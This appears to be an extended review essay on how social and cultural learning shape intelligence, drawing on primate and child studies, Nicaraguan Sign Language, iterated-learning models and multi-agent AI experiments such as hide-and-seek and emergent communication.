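To test the model, the researchers treated the outcome of each setting as a species and compared the correlations between traits with those in real primates. The middle column below covers simulated species that rely moderately on social learning, and the researchers place capuchins and chimpanzees in this group.

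| Traits compared | Model, mainly social learners | Model, moderate social learners | Primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.69 (0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry) |
| Brain size and juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Group size and juvenile period | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.57 |

The first two rows fit reasonably well, but the second largely repeats the first. Field researchers measure social learning by counting how often they see it, so Muthukrishna and colleagues multiplied each simulated species' copying rate by its group size. Among the mainly social learners, the resulting measure has a correlation of 0.98 with group size.

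The last two rows fit badly, especially for the moderate social learners that most resemble living primates. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the second learning stage in their model is closer to adolescence than to the whole juvenile period. If so, these data don't test that part of the model very well. The researchers also knew the primate correlations beforehand, although they say they didn't choose settings to match them. The model does offer an explanation for why brain size correlates with group size in primates but not in carnivores or hoofed animals, which learn less from one another.

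The primatologist Whiten (2017) argues in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* that it isn't obvious that culture should select for general intelligence, because social learning often reduces the need to think and explore for oneself. The model can't settle this, because it assumes that a bigger brain always makes an animal better at learning alone, even if the brain grew because of copying.

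The simulation also assumes the abilities that Henrich, Tomasello and Heyes disagree about. The researchers set the accuracy of copying as a fixed number, which they say includes theory of mind, imitation, teaching and tolerance of others. They suspect that if they had let it vary, either genetic or cultural evolution would have increased it, and the cultural route would be close to Heyes's view. They also suggest that competition among our primate ancestors may have improved mind-reading first, and that social learning then made use of it. Both suggestions are plausible, but the simulation doesn't test them.

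### Iterated learning

A child learns a language from people who once learned it themselves. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) studied the effect of this repetition, called iterated learning, in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*. Each learner in a chain hears some utterances, settles on a language, and produces the utterances that the next learner hears.

Suppose there are only two possible languages, A and B. Before hearing anything, every learner believes that A has a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. These starting probabilities are called the prior, and here they represent a weak innate bias. Each learner hears one utterance, which fits the wrong language 45% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the learner's belief in A then becomes:

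- after an utterance that fits A, (0.6 × 0.55) / (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45) = 0.647
- after an utterance that fits B, (0.6 × 0.45) / (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.551

The outcome depends on how learners turn these beliefs into a choice. If they sample, someone who gives A a probability of 0.647 adopts it 64.7% of the time. The child of an A-speaker then adopts A with probability 0.55 × 0.647 + 0.45 × 0.551 = 0.604, and the same calculation for the child of a B-speaker gives 0.594. The proportion x of A-speakers stops changing when x = 0.604x + 0.594(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6, the same as the learners' prior probability for A.

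Alternatively, learners may always choose the language they think is most likely. A's probability is above one half whatever they hear (0.647 or 0.551), so they choose A either way. From the first learner onwards, everyone speaks A, even though the initial bias towards it was only 60%.

If only 10% of utterances are wrong, an utterance that fits B reduces the belief in A to 0.14, so learners who choose the most likely language adopt whichever one the utterance fits. The chain switches from A to B 10% of the time and from B to A equally often, so each language has a 50% share in the long run and the bias has no effect. Samplers still settle at 60% for A. For learners who choose the most likely language, the bias starts to matter at 40% noise, where evidence for B exactly balances the bias towards A.

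*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a general proof by Griffiths and Kalish that chains of Bayesian learners converge to their prior when each learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior. In an experiment by Kalish and colleagues, each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The chains settled on an upward-sloping straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started with.

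If learners choose the most likely language, the strength of their bias may hardly matter. At 45% noise, any prior above 0.55 for language A makes everyone speak A. A gene that raised the prior from 0.6 to 0.99 wouldn't change which language people spoke, so natural selection wouldn't favour it. According to *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, cultural transmission can in this way prevent selection from acting on the strength of innate biases. We therefore can't infer a powerful language instinct from a feature that every language shares, because a slight preference, which might need very little code, could be enough to produce it.

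*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* discusses the objection that the structure could be in the learner all along. This is true of samplers, who start with a 60% preference for one language and end up using it 60% of the time. For learners who choose the likeliest language, the result also depends on how much information reaches them. Smith and Kirby, in *Natural Selection for Communication Favours the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure*, argue that selection favours this second kind of learner, for whom culture has more influence on the result. The noisy example suggests a possible reason. In it, two samplers picked at random share a language only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while two learners who choose the likeliest language always do.

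In *Restrictiveness matters*, the linguist Adger (2017) accepts iterated learning but thinks it needs specific cognitive constraints to account for real languages. The two-language example supports this view, because someone had to decide which two languages were possible, and that list is also innate knowledge.

An ordinary learner may already have some useful biases, though. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) uses small neural networks to study quantifiers, words such as "most" and "some". If most villagers sing loudly, then most villagers sing. But if an even number of villagers sing loudly, the total number who sing could still be odd, because others may sing quietly. Individual networks showed a learning bias towards quantifiers that behave consistently, as "most" does. Over chains of 300 generations, with ten networks per generation, this bias grew until such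 quantifiers reliably emerged, but only for some settings of how much of the parents' language each child network was trained on.

Repeated learning also isn't enough to make a language useful. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites work from 2015 in which languages degenerated if they only had to be easy to learn. The easiest language to learn would use one word for everything. When the learners also had to communicate, the languages became compositional, with each part of an expression carrying part of its meaning. So weak biases and repeated transmission can produce strong structure, but only among learners who already treat what others say as evidence and have some reason to make themselves understood.

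### Starting without a tendency to copy

Some recent models leave out part of this starting equipment. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) starts with 200 simulated foragers who all learn alone which mushrooms are safe to eat. Each mushroom species has several features, such as spots or a certain cap colour, and a hidden rule determines which combinations are edible. The foragers notice only some of the features at a time. Occasionally, a forager is born with a mutation that makes it use information from others.

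Taylor-Davies compared the number of social learners after 10,000 rounds with the number in control runs where the mutation had no effect. Selection favoured social learning most when foragers noticed a moderate share of the features. If they noticed very few, they had nothing useful to pass on, and if they noticed nearly all of them, they didn't need help. Solitary learning had to be good but not too good in the Cultural Brain model as well.

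In this simulation, a tendency to copy can therefore spread through a population that starts without it. The simulation doesn't explain how the ability to copy evolves, because a single mutation turns a solitary learner into a fully working social one, which can read others' choices or beliefs without error or penalty. Taylor-Davies acknowledges that this leaves out a huge amount of complexity.

Social learning may not require mind-reading. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), simulated agents look for rewards in a place whose layout can change. Some learn from watching an expert through simple methods, such as imitating it or being drawn to where it goes. They never work out what the expert wants or believes, but they can still acquire an internal model of the place that helps them after the expert has gone. However, the researchers supplied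 both the learning methods and a well-trained expert.

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Ha and Jeong in which agents had no built-in bias towards imitation, only deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. The agents still learned to copy, and paid particular attention to common behaviours and successful neighbours. Of these models, this one best supports the idea that a general learner can discover social learning for itself. But the agents could favour successful neighbours only because they had information about how well those neighbours were doing.

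The same review describes an agent that learned by watching a teacher act in a shared environment, without explicitly modelling the teacher's mind. The agent learned to use what it saw when its rewards were correlated with the teacher's. A robot in the village might likewise learn to watch people looking for something it also needed, but it would have much less reason to watch people tease one another.

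## What children and other apes show

In the Cultural Brain simulations, the researchers fixed how accurately the animals copied one another. Psychologists can measure that accuracy in real children and apes. They can also see how growing up in unusual company, or with very little company, affects a child's or an ape's social skills.

### The same tests for toddlers and apes

If humans were cleverer than other apes in general, a toddler should do better than a chimpanzee by about the same margin on every kind of problem. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from other people, a toddler too young for school should be ahead only on social problems. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They studied 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 living in African sanctuaries,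 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 living at a care centre in Indonesia.

Each participant attempted sixteen tasks over several days. In one physical task, an experimenter hid a reward and then moved it. In one social task, she signaled where the reward was, and in another she demonstrated how to solve a problem with no obvious solution. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
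|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved specialised social skills, which appear early and let children learn everything else from the people around them.

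The social average gives equal weight to three scales, even though one of them, social learning, consists of only three trials. Without that scale, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 points to 20. Participants could also get some answers right by luck in nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones, so an ape that didn't understand the tasks would have scored much lower on the social ones.

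Some tasks broke the pattern of children leading on social tasks and tying on physical ones. Chimpanzees were as good as children at pointing to get a hidden reward, and much better at using a stick to reach one, although each participant had only one try with the stick. Children were better at locating a reward from the noise it made or the way it changed the look of whatever covered it. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. This would fit Byrnes's general learner much better than a specifically social adaptation would. The researchers think that even this general ability may have evolved first for understanding people, but their data can't show whether it did.

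Later comparisons mostly agree about the children. Wobber (2014) found that children and apes differed more in how they developed on social tasks than on physical ones, and that some of the children's social skills emerged especially early. Results from other species make the test battery look less informative. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons, which scored largely like apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). Ravens did too, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. A chimpanzee's brain is roughly twice the size of a baboon's, so either the extra size does little for these skills or the battery is too coarse to detect the difference. If it is too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is also weaker evidence that their physical skills are similar.

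### Were the apes at a disadvantage?

In the Los Angeles Times article *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, the primatologist Frans de Waal objected that the toddlers had testers of their own species and the apes did not. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that the tester's species mattered. The children were also shyer than the apes in the test room, and boldness made no difference to anyone's social scores.

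They also pointed out that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred dogs to live with them. This suggests that selection can improve performance on social tasks. But few people would conclude that dogs are more socially intelligent than chimpanzees, so the tasks may partly measure how readily an animal pays attention to humans.

Upbringing is harder to rule out than the choice of tester. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine studies that compared apes with children directly, including this one. In all nine, only the apes were tested in cages. In eight, every ape was older than every child. The children had also spent their lives among people who pointed things out to them, while most of the apes had not. Leavens and colleagues compare this with the intelligence tests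 the US Army gave recruits a century ago. Immigrants who had lived longer in America scored higher because they knew more English and more American customs, but the psychologist Carl Brigham inferred that the recent arrivals came from less intelligent stock. He later withdrew the claim.

Small differences in procedure can produce a large difference between species' results. In one of the nine studies, about half of the one-year-olds pointed at toys they couldn't reach, while every ape went as close as it could to the food before gesturing. But the toys were less than two metres away, and the food was six metres away. When Leavens and others offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the children's distance, about half of them gestured without moving closer.

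Tomasello and Call (2008) replied to similar criticisms from the primatologist Christophe Boesch. They argued that experimenters had controlled for most of these problems, and that there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones. If anything, they wrote, apes raised by humans seem to have more. This helps to defend experiments on captive apes, but in arguing it they also conceded that upbringing affects the results.

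Losing a mother may also affect a chimpanzee's social skills. Many sanctuary chimpanzees were orphaned by the bushmeat and pet trades. *Early social deprivation negatively affects social skill acquisition* (2014) compared how long orphaned and mother-raised juvenile chimpanzees could keep a game going and whether it ended in aggression. As its title indicates, the orphans' social skills had suffered. Comparing a typical sanctuary chimpanzee with a German toddler who has two parents is therefore uneven.

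### Apes raised among people

Apes with a more human upbringing offer a better comparison. Lyn, Russell and Hopkins (2010), in *The Impact of Environment on the Comprehension of Declarative Communication in Apes*, tested whether chimpanzees and bonobos understood signals used to inform rather than to demand, such as pointing to where something is. Apes that had grown up with people who communicated with them all day understood these signals better than apes raised in standard laboratory housing, where people mainly fed and looked after them. Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, criticised Herrmann's comparison for not controlling for upbringing, and Leavens and colleagues consider the 2011 study a refutation of the comparison's claim about communication.

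Upbringing seems to affect copying too. In 1993 Tomasello, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger compared how well children, chimpanzees raised by their mothers and chimpanzees raised by humans copied actions with objects. The mother-raised chimpanzees were much worse than the other two groups, which did about equally well when copying immediately. Only a few apes took part. Tomasello (2018) recalls concluding from his early experiments that chimpanzees emulated, meaning that they reproduced a result in their own way, while children imitated the movements themselves. He had to soften this simple contrast after later work, some of it by his own team.

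No ape raised by humans has learned a human language as a child does. The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought up a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son in the 1930s. She learned to point to her nose when they asked where it was, but she never spoke. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers, could carry out hundreds of unfamiliar spoken requests at eight, about as reliably as a two-year-old girl. But when he made his own messages on a keyboard of symbols, he rarely used more than two or three, whereas children soon speak in full sentences.

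So upbringing explains more of the gap than the original test scores suggest, but not all of it. If a family in the foreign village adopted a young chimpanzee along with the girl, only the girl would learn to talk with the villagers. Something in her genes must explain the difference, but it could just as easily be a stronger general learning ability as anything specifically social.

### What do babies inherit?

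The children in these experiments were two and a half and had already spent thousands of hours with people who named things, followed their gaze and played copying games with them. The test scores can't show how much of the children's skill was there from the start, which is what Tomasello and Heyes disagree about.

Tomasello calls the human speciality shared intentionality. When the girl and a villager look at the goat together, each knows that the other is looking and that they are doing it together. He thinks humans almost certainly evolved the skills and motives for this as an adaptation to life in cultural groups. Only a child with these adaptations can acquire language and culture, which then greatly extend what the child can think.

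Heyes calls imitation and mind-reading "cognitive gadgets" and compares them to literacy. People have been writing for only about five thousand years, so nobody has genes for reading. Even so, practised readers read quickly and automatically, and part of the brain becomes specialised for it. Heyes argues that a skill can therefore look like an evolved mechanism in every adult even if each of them learned it from other people. In her view, children inherit only the temperament, attention and general learning that make it possible to acquire such skills. Neither she nor Tomasello thinks that children are born with grammar, and the genome is large enough to encode what either of them proposes is inherited.

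Imitation is a good test of whether a social skill is inborn or learned. A baby can't see her own face, so to copy someone who sticks out their tongue, she must connect a movement she sees with one she can only feel. She might be born with a mechanism that makes this connection. On Heyes's account, she learns it, largely because adults copy her. When she smiles and her father smiles back, she sees a smile while she feels herself making one, and after many repetitions the two become linked. Ordinary associative learning, which connects events that occur together, would be enough to form this link.

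In the 1970s Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns can imitate. If they can, they haven't had time to learn it this way. According to *Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, a person showed babies aged 12 to 17 days a passive face and then gestures such as opening the mouth or sticking out the tongue. Observers who hadn't seen this person watched videos of the babies and judged which gesture each one seemed to be copying.

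Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues carried out a much larger test in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016). They recruited 106 babies and showed them eleven displays at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. Nine were faces, hand movements and sounds, and the other two were objects that moved a little like a mouth or a tongue, so the researchers could check whether babies stuck out their tongues more at a protruding tongue than at any of the other ten displays.

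The babies did not imitate the gestures they saw. They stuck out their tongues just as often at happy faces, sad faces and open mouths as at a protruding tongue. Testing nine gestures at four ages gave 36 chances to detect imitation. In 14 of these, the babies made the matching gesture significantly more often than in response to at least one other display, but never significantly more often than in response to all ten. Oostenbroek and colleagues could also reproduce the older positive results by leaving out most of the controls. When they compared a protruding tongue only with an open mouth, the babies appeared to imitate at one week and at nine weeks.

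Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, took this as evidence that humans learn to imitate. Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that the babies had imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages, though according to *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) their analysis was statistically liberal. The 2020 paper's main result, that these differences didn't predict early social cognitive behaviour, is a problem for the view that newborn imitation is the foundation of later social skills. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, examined videos of 42 babies in their first days of life frame by frame and reported that they did imitate tongue, head and finger movements.

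The large study has the better controls, and it makes a robust imitation mechanism at birth look unlikely. This supports Heyes, but less than it first appears to, because inherited traits can develop after birth, as teeth do. An inherited ability to imitate could mature at six months, but by then babies have also had six months of practice, so it would be hard to distinguish from a learned one. The result matters less to Tomasello's theory, which depends mainly on the sharing of attention, which appears at around nine months. Henrich could also accept the result. According to Holmes (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich thinks that evolution favoured an innate tendency to imitate others. A child might inherit a strong wish to copy people but have to learn how to do it.

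### Children with too little company

It would be unethical to raise a child alone to see what she would learn. The nearest thing to a proper experiment is the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. It took place in Romania, where many young children were already living in institutions with few carers. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the project began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, aged 22 months on average. The researchers excluded children with genetic syndromes or fetal alcohol syndrome, then drew names from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families they had found and trained and which half would stay in the institutions. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

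Foster care helped, but the children did not catch up with those raised at home. Charles Nelson and colleagues (2007) found that, at four and a half, children assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay in an institution and 109 for those raised at home. *Early stress exposure* mentions signs that leaving an institution early was especially important.

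Social development improved as well. Anna Smyke and colleagues (2010) found that about half of the foster children had a secure attachment to a carer at three and a half, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. Some benefits lasted, and the foster children were less irritable than the others at 16 (*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*).

The random draw makes the comparison between the two institutional groups unusually trustworthy. The comparison probably understates the effect of foster care, though, because the researchers didn't prevent anyone from leaving an institution, and many of the children assigned to stay later moved to families. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age twelve, the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions. Comparisons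 with the children raised at home are less reliable, because the families who gave up their children may have differed in other ways. The review *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* rated all six of the project's reports that it covered as raising some concerns about bias.

The follow-up at twelve also linked early deprivation to poorer associative learning, and poorer associative learning to social problems. These are statistical associations, not direct results of the draw. But Heyes assigns general abilities of this sort to the inherited base, so even that base may need a reasonable upbringing to develop properly.

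The trial can't isolate the effect of social contact because foster care changed the children's conversation, play, daily routine and level of stress all at once. The children who stayed in institutions also had some social input, since they had staff and other children around them and learned Romanian. A robot that spent two years in a poorly staffed nursery might learn slowly for lack of examples, but stress wouldn't harm it the way it can damage a child's developing brain.

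The critic who told Byrnes that a learner needs others to imitate was right that no brilliant people are known to have been feral children. These children are a more extreme test, but a weak one, because nobody knows what they were like before they were isolated. In 1800 a boy of about twelve, later named Victor, came out of the woods in Aveyron in southern France. He never learned to speak. The physician Philippe Pinel thought he had been intellectually disabled from birth, which might also explain why his parents had abandoned him. Jean Itard, who spent years trying to teach him, blamed his isolation, and there was no way to find out which of them was right.

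The better documented cases of children raised in isolation usually involve abuse. Genie, whom Californian authorities found in 1970 when she was thirteen, had spent most of her life tied up in a room, and her father beat her for making noise. She later learned many words but little grammar. Isolation may well be the reason, but malnutrition, injury or terror may also explain it. Other cases may not have happened as reported. The most famous story of children raised by wolves, about two girls in India called Amala and Kamala, depends almost entirely on the account of the missionary who ran their orphanage.

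### A new language in Nicaragua

Deaf children in Nicaragua had the company of their families but no language they could perceive. Before the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans stayed at home and rarely met one another. Many developed "home signs", systems of gestures for use with their relatives. These had some of the rudiments of a language but varied widely from person to person, and no shared sign language emerged.

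In 1977 a school for special education in Managua expanded and took in about fifty deaf pupils. A vocational school opened in 1981, and by then there were more than 200 pupils. Science News' *Deaf kids establish own sign language* adds that the pupils all had hearing parents and knew no deaf adults who signed. The teachers tried to teach them Spanish, with little success. But the pupils built a common system out of gestures among themselves, and each new group of children learned it from the older ones.

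In *Children creating core properties of language*, Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) found that the younger children were also changing the language. The researchers showed thirty deaf signers an animated cartoon and asked them to tell its story to a friend. All had started signing by the age of six, but some had joined the community in its earliest years and others much later. The researchers looked at how the signers described movements such as rolling down a hill. A hand can show the rolling and the descent in one motion, which is how the event looks. Languages usually separate the two, as English does in "rolling down". For comparison, the researchers recorded the gestures that ten hearing Nicaraguans made while telling the story in Spanish.

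| Group | Rolling and descent in one movement | Rolling and descent in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Signers who joined 1984–1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

Some rows add up to more than 100% because one description could include both forms. Hearing people never separated the two elements in their gestures, so the children can't have copied the separation from them. The earliest signers sometimes separated the elements, and later signers made this the normal way of signing.

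Separating the elements loses some information, since "roll, descend" could mean that the cat rolled first and then went down. Some signers repeated the first sign, as in "roll descend roll", to show that both happened at once. They could also put the whole phrase inside a longer one. Signers from all three periods used this kind of repetition, and the hearing speakers never did.

The earliest signers still use the older forms, although they have been signing the longest. They were already adolescents when the children who arrived in the mid-1980s were changing the language, and they never fully adopted the changes. Senghas and colleagues infer that children can take a language apart and rebuild it in ways that adolescents and adults can't.

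As Byrnes pointed out, nobody had shown the children this grammar, which is a problem for the view that learners only absorb what is already in their culture. Senghas and colleagues likewise say their results conflict with an account by Tomasello, who traces the structure of language to cultural history and not to the way children learn. They think children are predisposed to break messages into parts and put the parts in order. They leave open how that predisposition arose, and suggest that languages and learning abilities probably shaped each other. The predisposition needn't be specific to language, because any learner with a limited memory would benefit from breaking things into reusable pieces.

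Those who emphasise culture can also point to Nicaragua. Earlier generations of deaf children there had the same kind of brain, but no shared language appeared until dozens of deaf children met every day. The founders developed only part of the language, and new learners developed the rest from what the founders had made. This closely resembles the chains of learners in Kirby's models. In HealthDay's *Kids Give Language Its Shape*, Senghas stressed the importance of social interaction.

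The same community provides some of the best evidence for Heyes's view of mind-reading. Jennie Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested whether signers understood that a person can act on a false belief, using pictures so that the test required little language. The older signers, who were in their twenties, had few signs for thinking and knowing, and they did worse than the younger ones. Two years later they had learned more of these signs, and their scores had improved. Very few people took part, and people who do badly on one test may still have some idea that others can be mistaken. But the result is hard to explain if a full understanding of false beliefs matures without much help from conversation.

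The emergence of Nicaraguan Sign Language suggests that the robot in the village, if it were a good enough learner, might not need teachers who already have a language. It would still need other learners, a reason to communicate with them, and probably successors who could improve on what it had done.

### Why machines might not need the same things

All this evidence concerns one kind of learner, with a body and a childhood. If children lose the ability to reshape a language as they grow up, that is a fact about human brains. A programmer could build a learner that never loses this ability, or start a new learner whenever the old one becomes less flexible. The robot could also share its experiences directly with a thousand robots in other villages, so that they all learn from a single upbringing. Holekamp and Miikkulainen (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence in all animals and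 machines*, consider the cultural intelligence hypothesis of limited use for similar reasons. They want a theory that explains general intelligence in every species that has it and predicts when people could build it into machines. Octopuses, for example, solve problems even though they never meet their parents and nobody teaches them.

However, every human cortex that has become socially intelligent did so among other people, so Byrnes's existence proof establishes only that the algorithm works with that kind of experience. Byrnes accepts that a programmer would have to provide a suitable environment, but he doesn't expect this to be hard. He guesses that a learner with the right algorithm and rewards could manage with some simulated exercises, such as stacking blocks, and free two-way access to the internet, especially YouTube.

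Human babies probably couldn't become socially intelligent without upbringing. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) had nine-month-old American babies spend twelve sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. The babies learned to distinguish two Mandarin sounds that English speakers find hard to tell apart. Other babies watched the same speakers on video and showed no measurable learning. They may have needed someone who responded to them, or they may have paid less attention to a screen, and inattention would be much easier to fix in a program.

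## Experiments with agents that start without human data

In the most direct tests of whether a short learning program can become socially intelligent, researchers start a neural network from random connection strengths, give it a goal and other networks to interact with, and keep all human examples away from it. A similar experiment with people would mean raising a group of children without adults or language to see what they invent, which would be unethical. Most of the well-known software experiments date from 2017 to 2022. Many researchers have since turned to agents built on language models, but a few have continued without human data and got some surprisingly good results.

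Many of these experiments use self-play, in which agents learn only by interacting with copies or variants of themselves. Self-play has had its greatest success in board games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no human games, and after three days of self-play it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes very little more. The analogy fits social life poorly because Go has one opponent and fixed rules, and a player can win without anyone understanding her.

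### Other learners as a source of new problems

A learner stops improving when there is nothing left to learn from its environment. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones on the board to surround as much territory as possible. Once she finds the best solution, which is to put them all along the edge, she has nothing more to learn. If a second player places white stones in reply, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

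Leibo and colleagues use the term autocurriculum for the series of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt. Suppose Ann finds a way to beat Bob. Bob's old habits stop working, so trying to do better leads him to behaviour he has never tried. If he finds something that works, Ann has a new problem. Neither of them has to be curious, because each explores simply by trying to win.

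Cooperation can also create new problems. When herders share a pasture, each gains by adding another animal, but together they ruin the pasture. The herders might agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but each would prefer someone else to do the punishing, which creates a second problem. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2018 simulation in which some agents learned to punish others for taking too much. The researchers had given the agents a built-in dislike of unequal rewards, the kind of social drive that Byrnes expects the brainstem to supply.

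An autocurriculum can go in cycles without making progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock will soon need to beat paper, then scissors, then rock again. Agents that forget their old opponents can cycle in the same way in much more complex games. Programmers usually prevent this by making agents play against a varied set of their earlier versions. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans avoid such cycles because culture gives them an exceptionally long memory. They leave open how to reproduce cumulative culture in a computer.

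Leibo later developed the idea into a research programme with a different group of colleagues, including Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that AI is limited more by a shortage of new data than by its ability to absorb it. They say a program that had read everything written before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted the result. A lone agent can generate its own data by acting, but in a small, stable world it soon settles into a routine and sees nothing new. Other agents would keep that world changing. The researchers aim for "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates the conditions for the next. They expect that competition between strangers will not be enough. Agents would also have to form relationships with particular individuals, and groups of agents would have to become units in their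 own right, as groups of cells did when they formed bodies.

Evans and colleagues would recommend roughly this approach to someone who wanted to build a society instead of a single seed program, but so far it is mostly a proposal. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues admit that existing multi-agent algorithms still fail to produce innovations that build on one another. In two-player zero-sum games, agents narrow their play as they improve, until they use only a few strategies that beat each other in a circle. Agents that learn from others don't innovate further, because they can acquire only what another agent already does.

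### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a world with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of them. After that, each hider gained 1 point per step if all hiders were hidden and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but got no reward for touching them. They lost 10 points if they strayed too far from the play area.

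| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
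| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The simulation unintentionally let agents ride a box, because they could still push themselves along while standing on the box they were holding.

A short learning rule and a simple reward were therefore enough to produce some teamwork and tool use that the reward did not specify. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for the same shelter, and teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a hider alone. But the agents had no way to talk, and by default they all ran the same network. Hiders needed to predict where the seekers could see, which is a simple part of understanding another mind, but the game did not require them to recognize that a seeker had a false belief.

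The agents' skills also remained largely specific to the game. Baker and colleagues tested them separately on abilities such as navigation, building and remembering hidden objects. In several of these tests, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or did better in the end than agents starting from random settings, but the differences weren't drastic.

The agents practiced far more than a person could. A child who played one game a minute for twelve hours a day would need more than 1,400 years to play 380 million games. Computers play much faster, and the agents reached the ramp-locking stage in 34 hours. When the researchers kept the same learning rule but cut the experience used for each update from 64,000 chunks to 16,000, training never succeeded, so someone who had tried only the smaller version would have concluded that the program didn't work. Varying the layout less also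 led to fewer strategies.

### Inventing a code

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, gave a group of learning agents something to communicate about. They placed the agents on a flat surface with coloured landmarks and gave each one a private goal, such as getting the red agent to go to the green landmark. The agent that had to move didn't know the goal. Agents could send any of twenty symbols, which had no meaning at first. All the agents shared one reward for achieving everyone's goals.

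The agents developed symbols for the landmarks' colours, for actions such as going and looking, and, when there were three agents, for each other. They could combine these, using one symbol for the agent, another for the place and another for the action. When there were two agents, they usually sent the symbol for "go" first, since the listener could set off towards the middle of the landmarks before hearing which one to visit. In the larger groups the symbols had no fixed order. In test runs, the average reward rose from −0.92 without communication to −0.39 with it. If the researchers turned off the symbols but let agents see where others were looking, the agents pointed by gazing at the landmark. If the listener could neither see nor hear the other agents, they pushed it to the landmark.

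Even this very simple language needed extra rewards to develop. Mordatch and Abbeel rewarded agents for reusing symbols that were already common, which discouraged synonyms, and for sending messages that let others predict their goals. A strict limit on the number of symbols worked badly because the agents got stuck using one symbol for several ideas.

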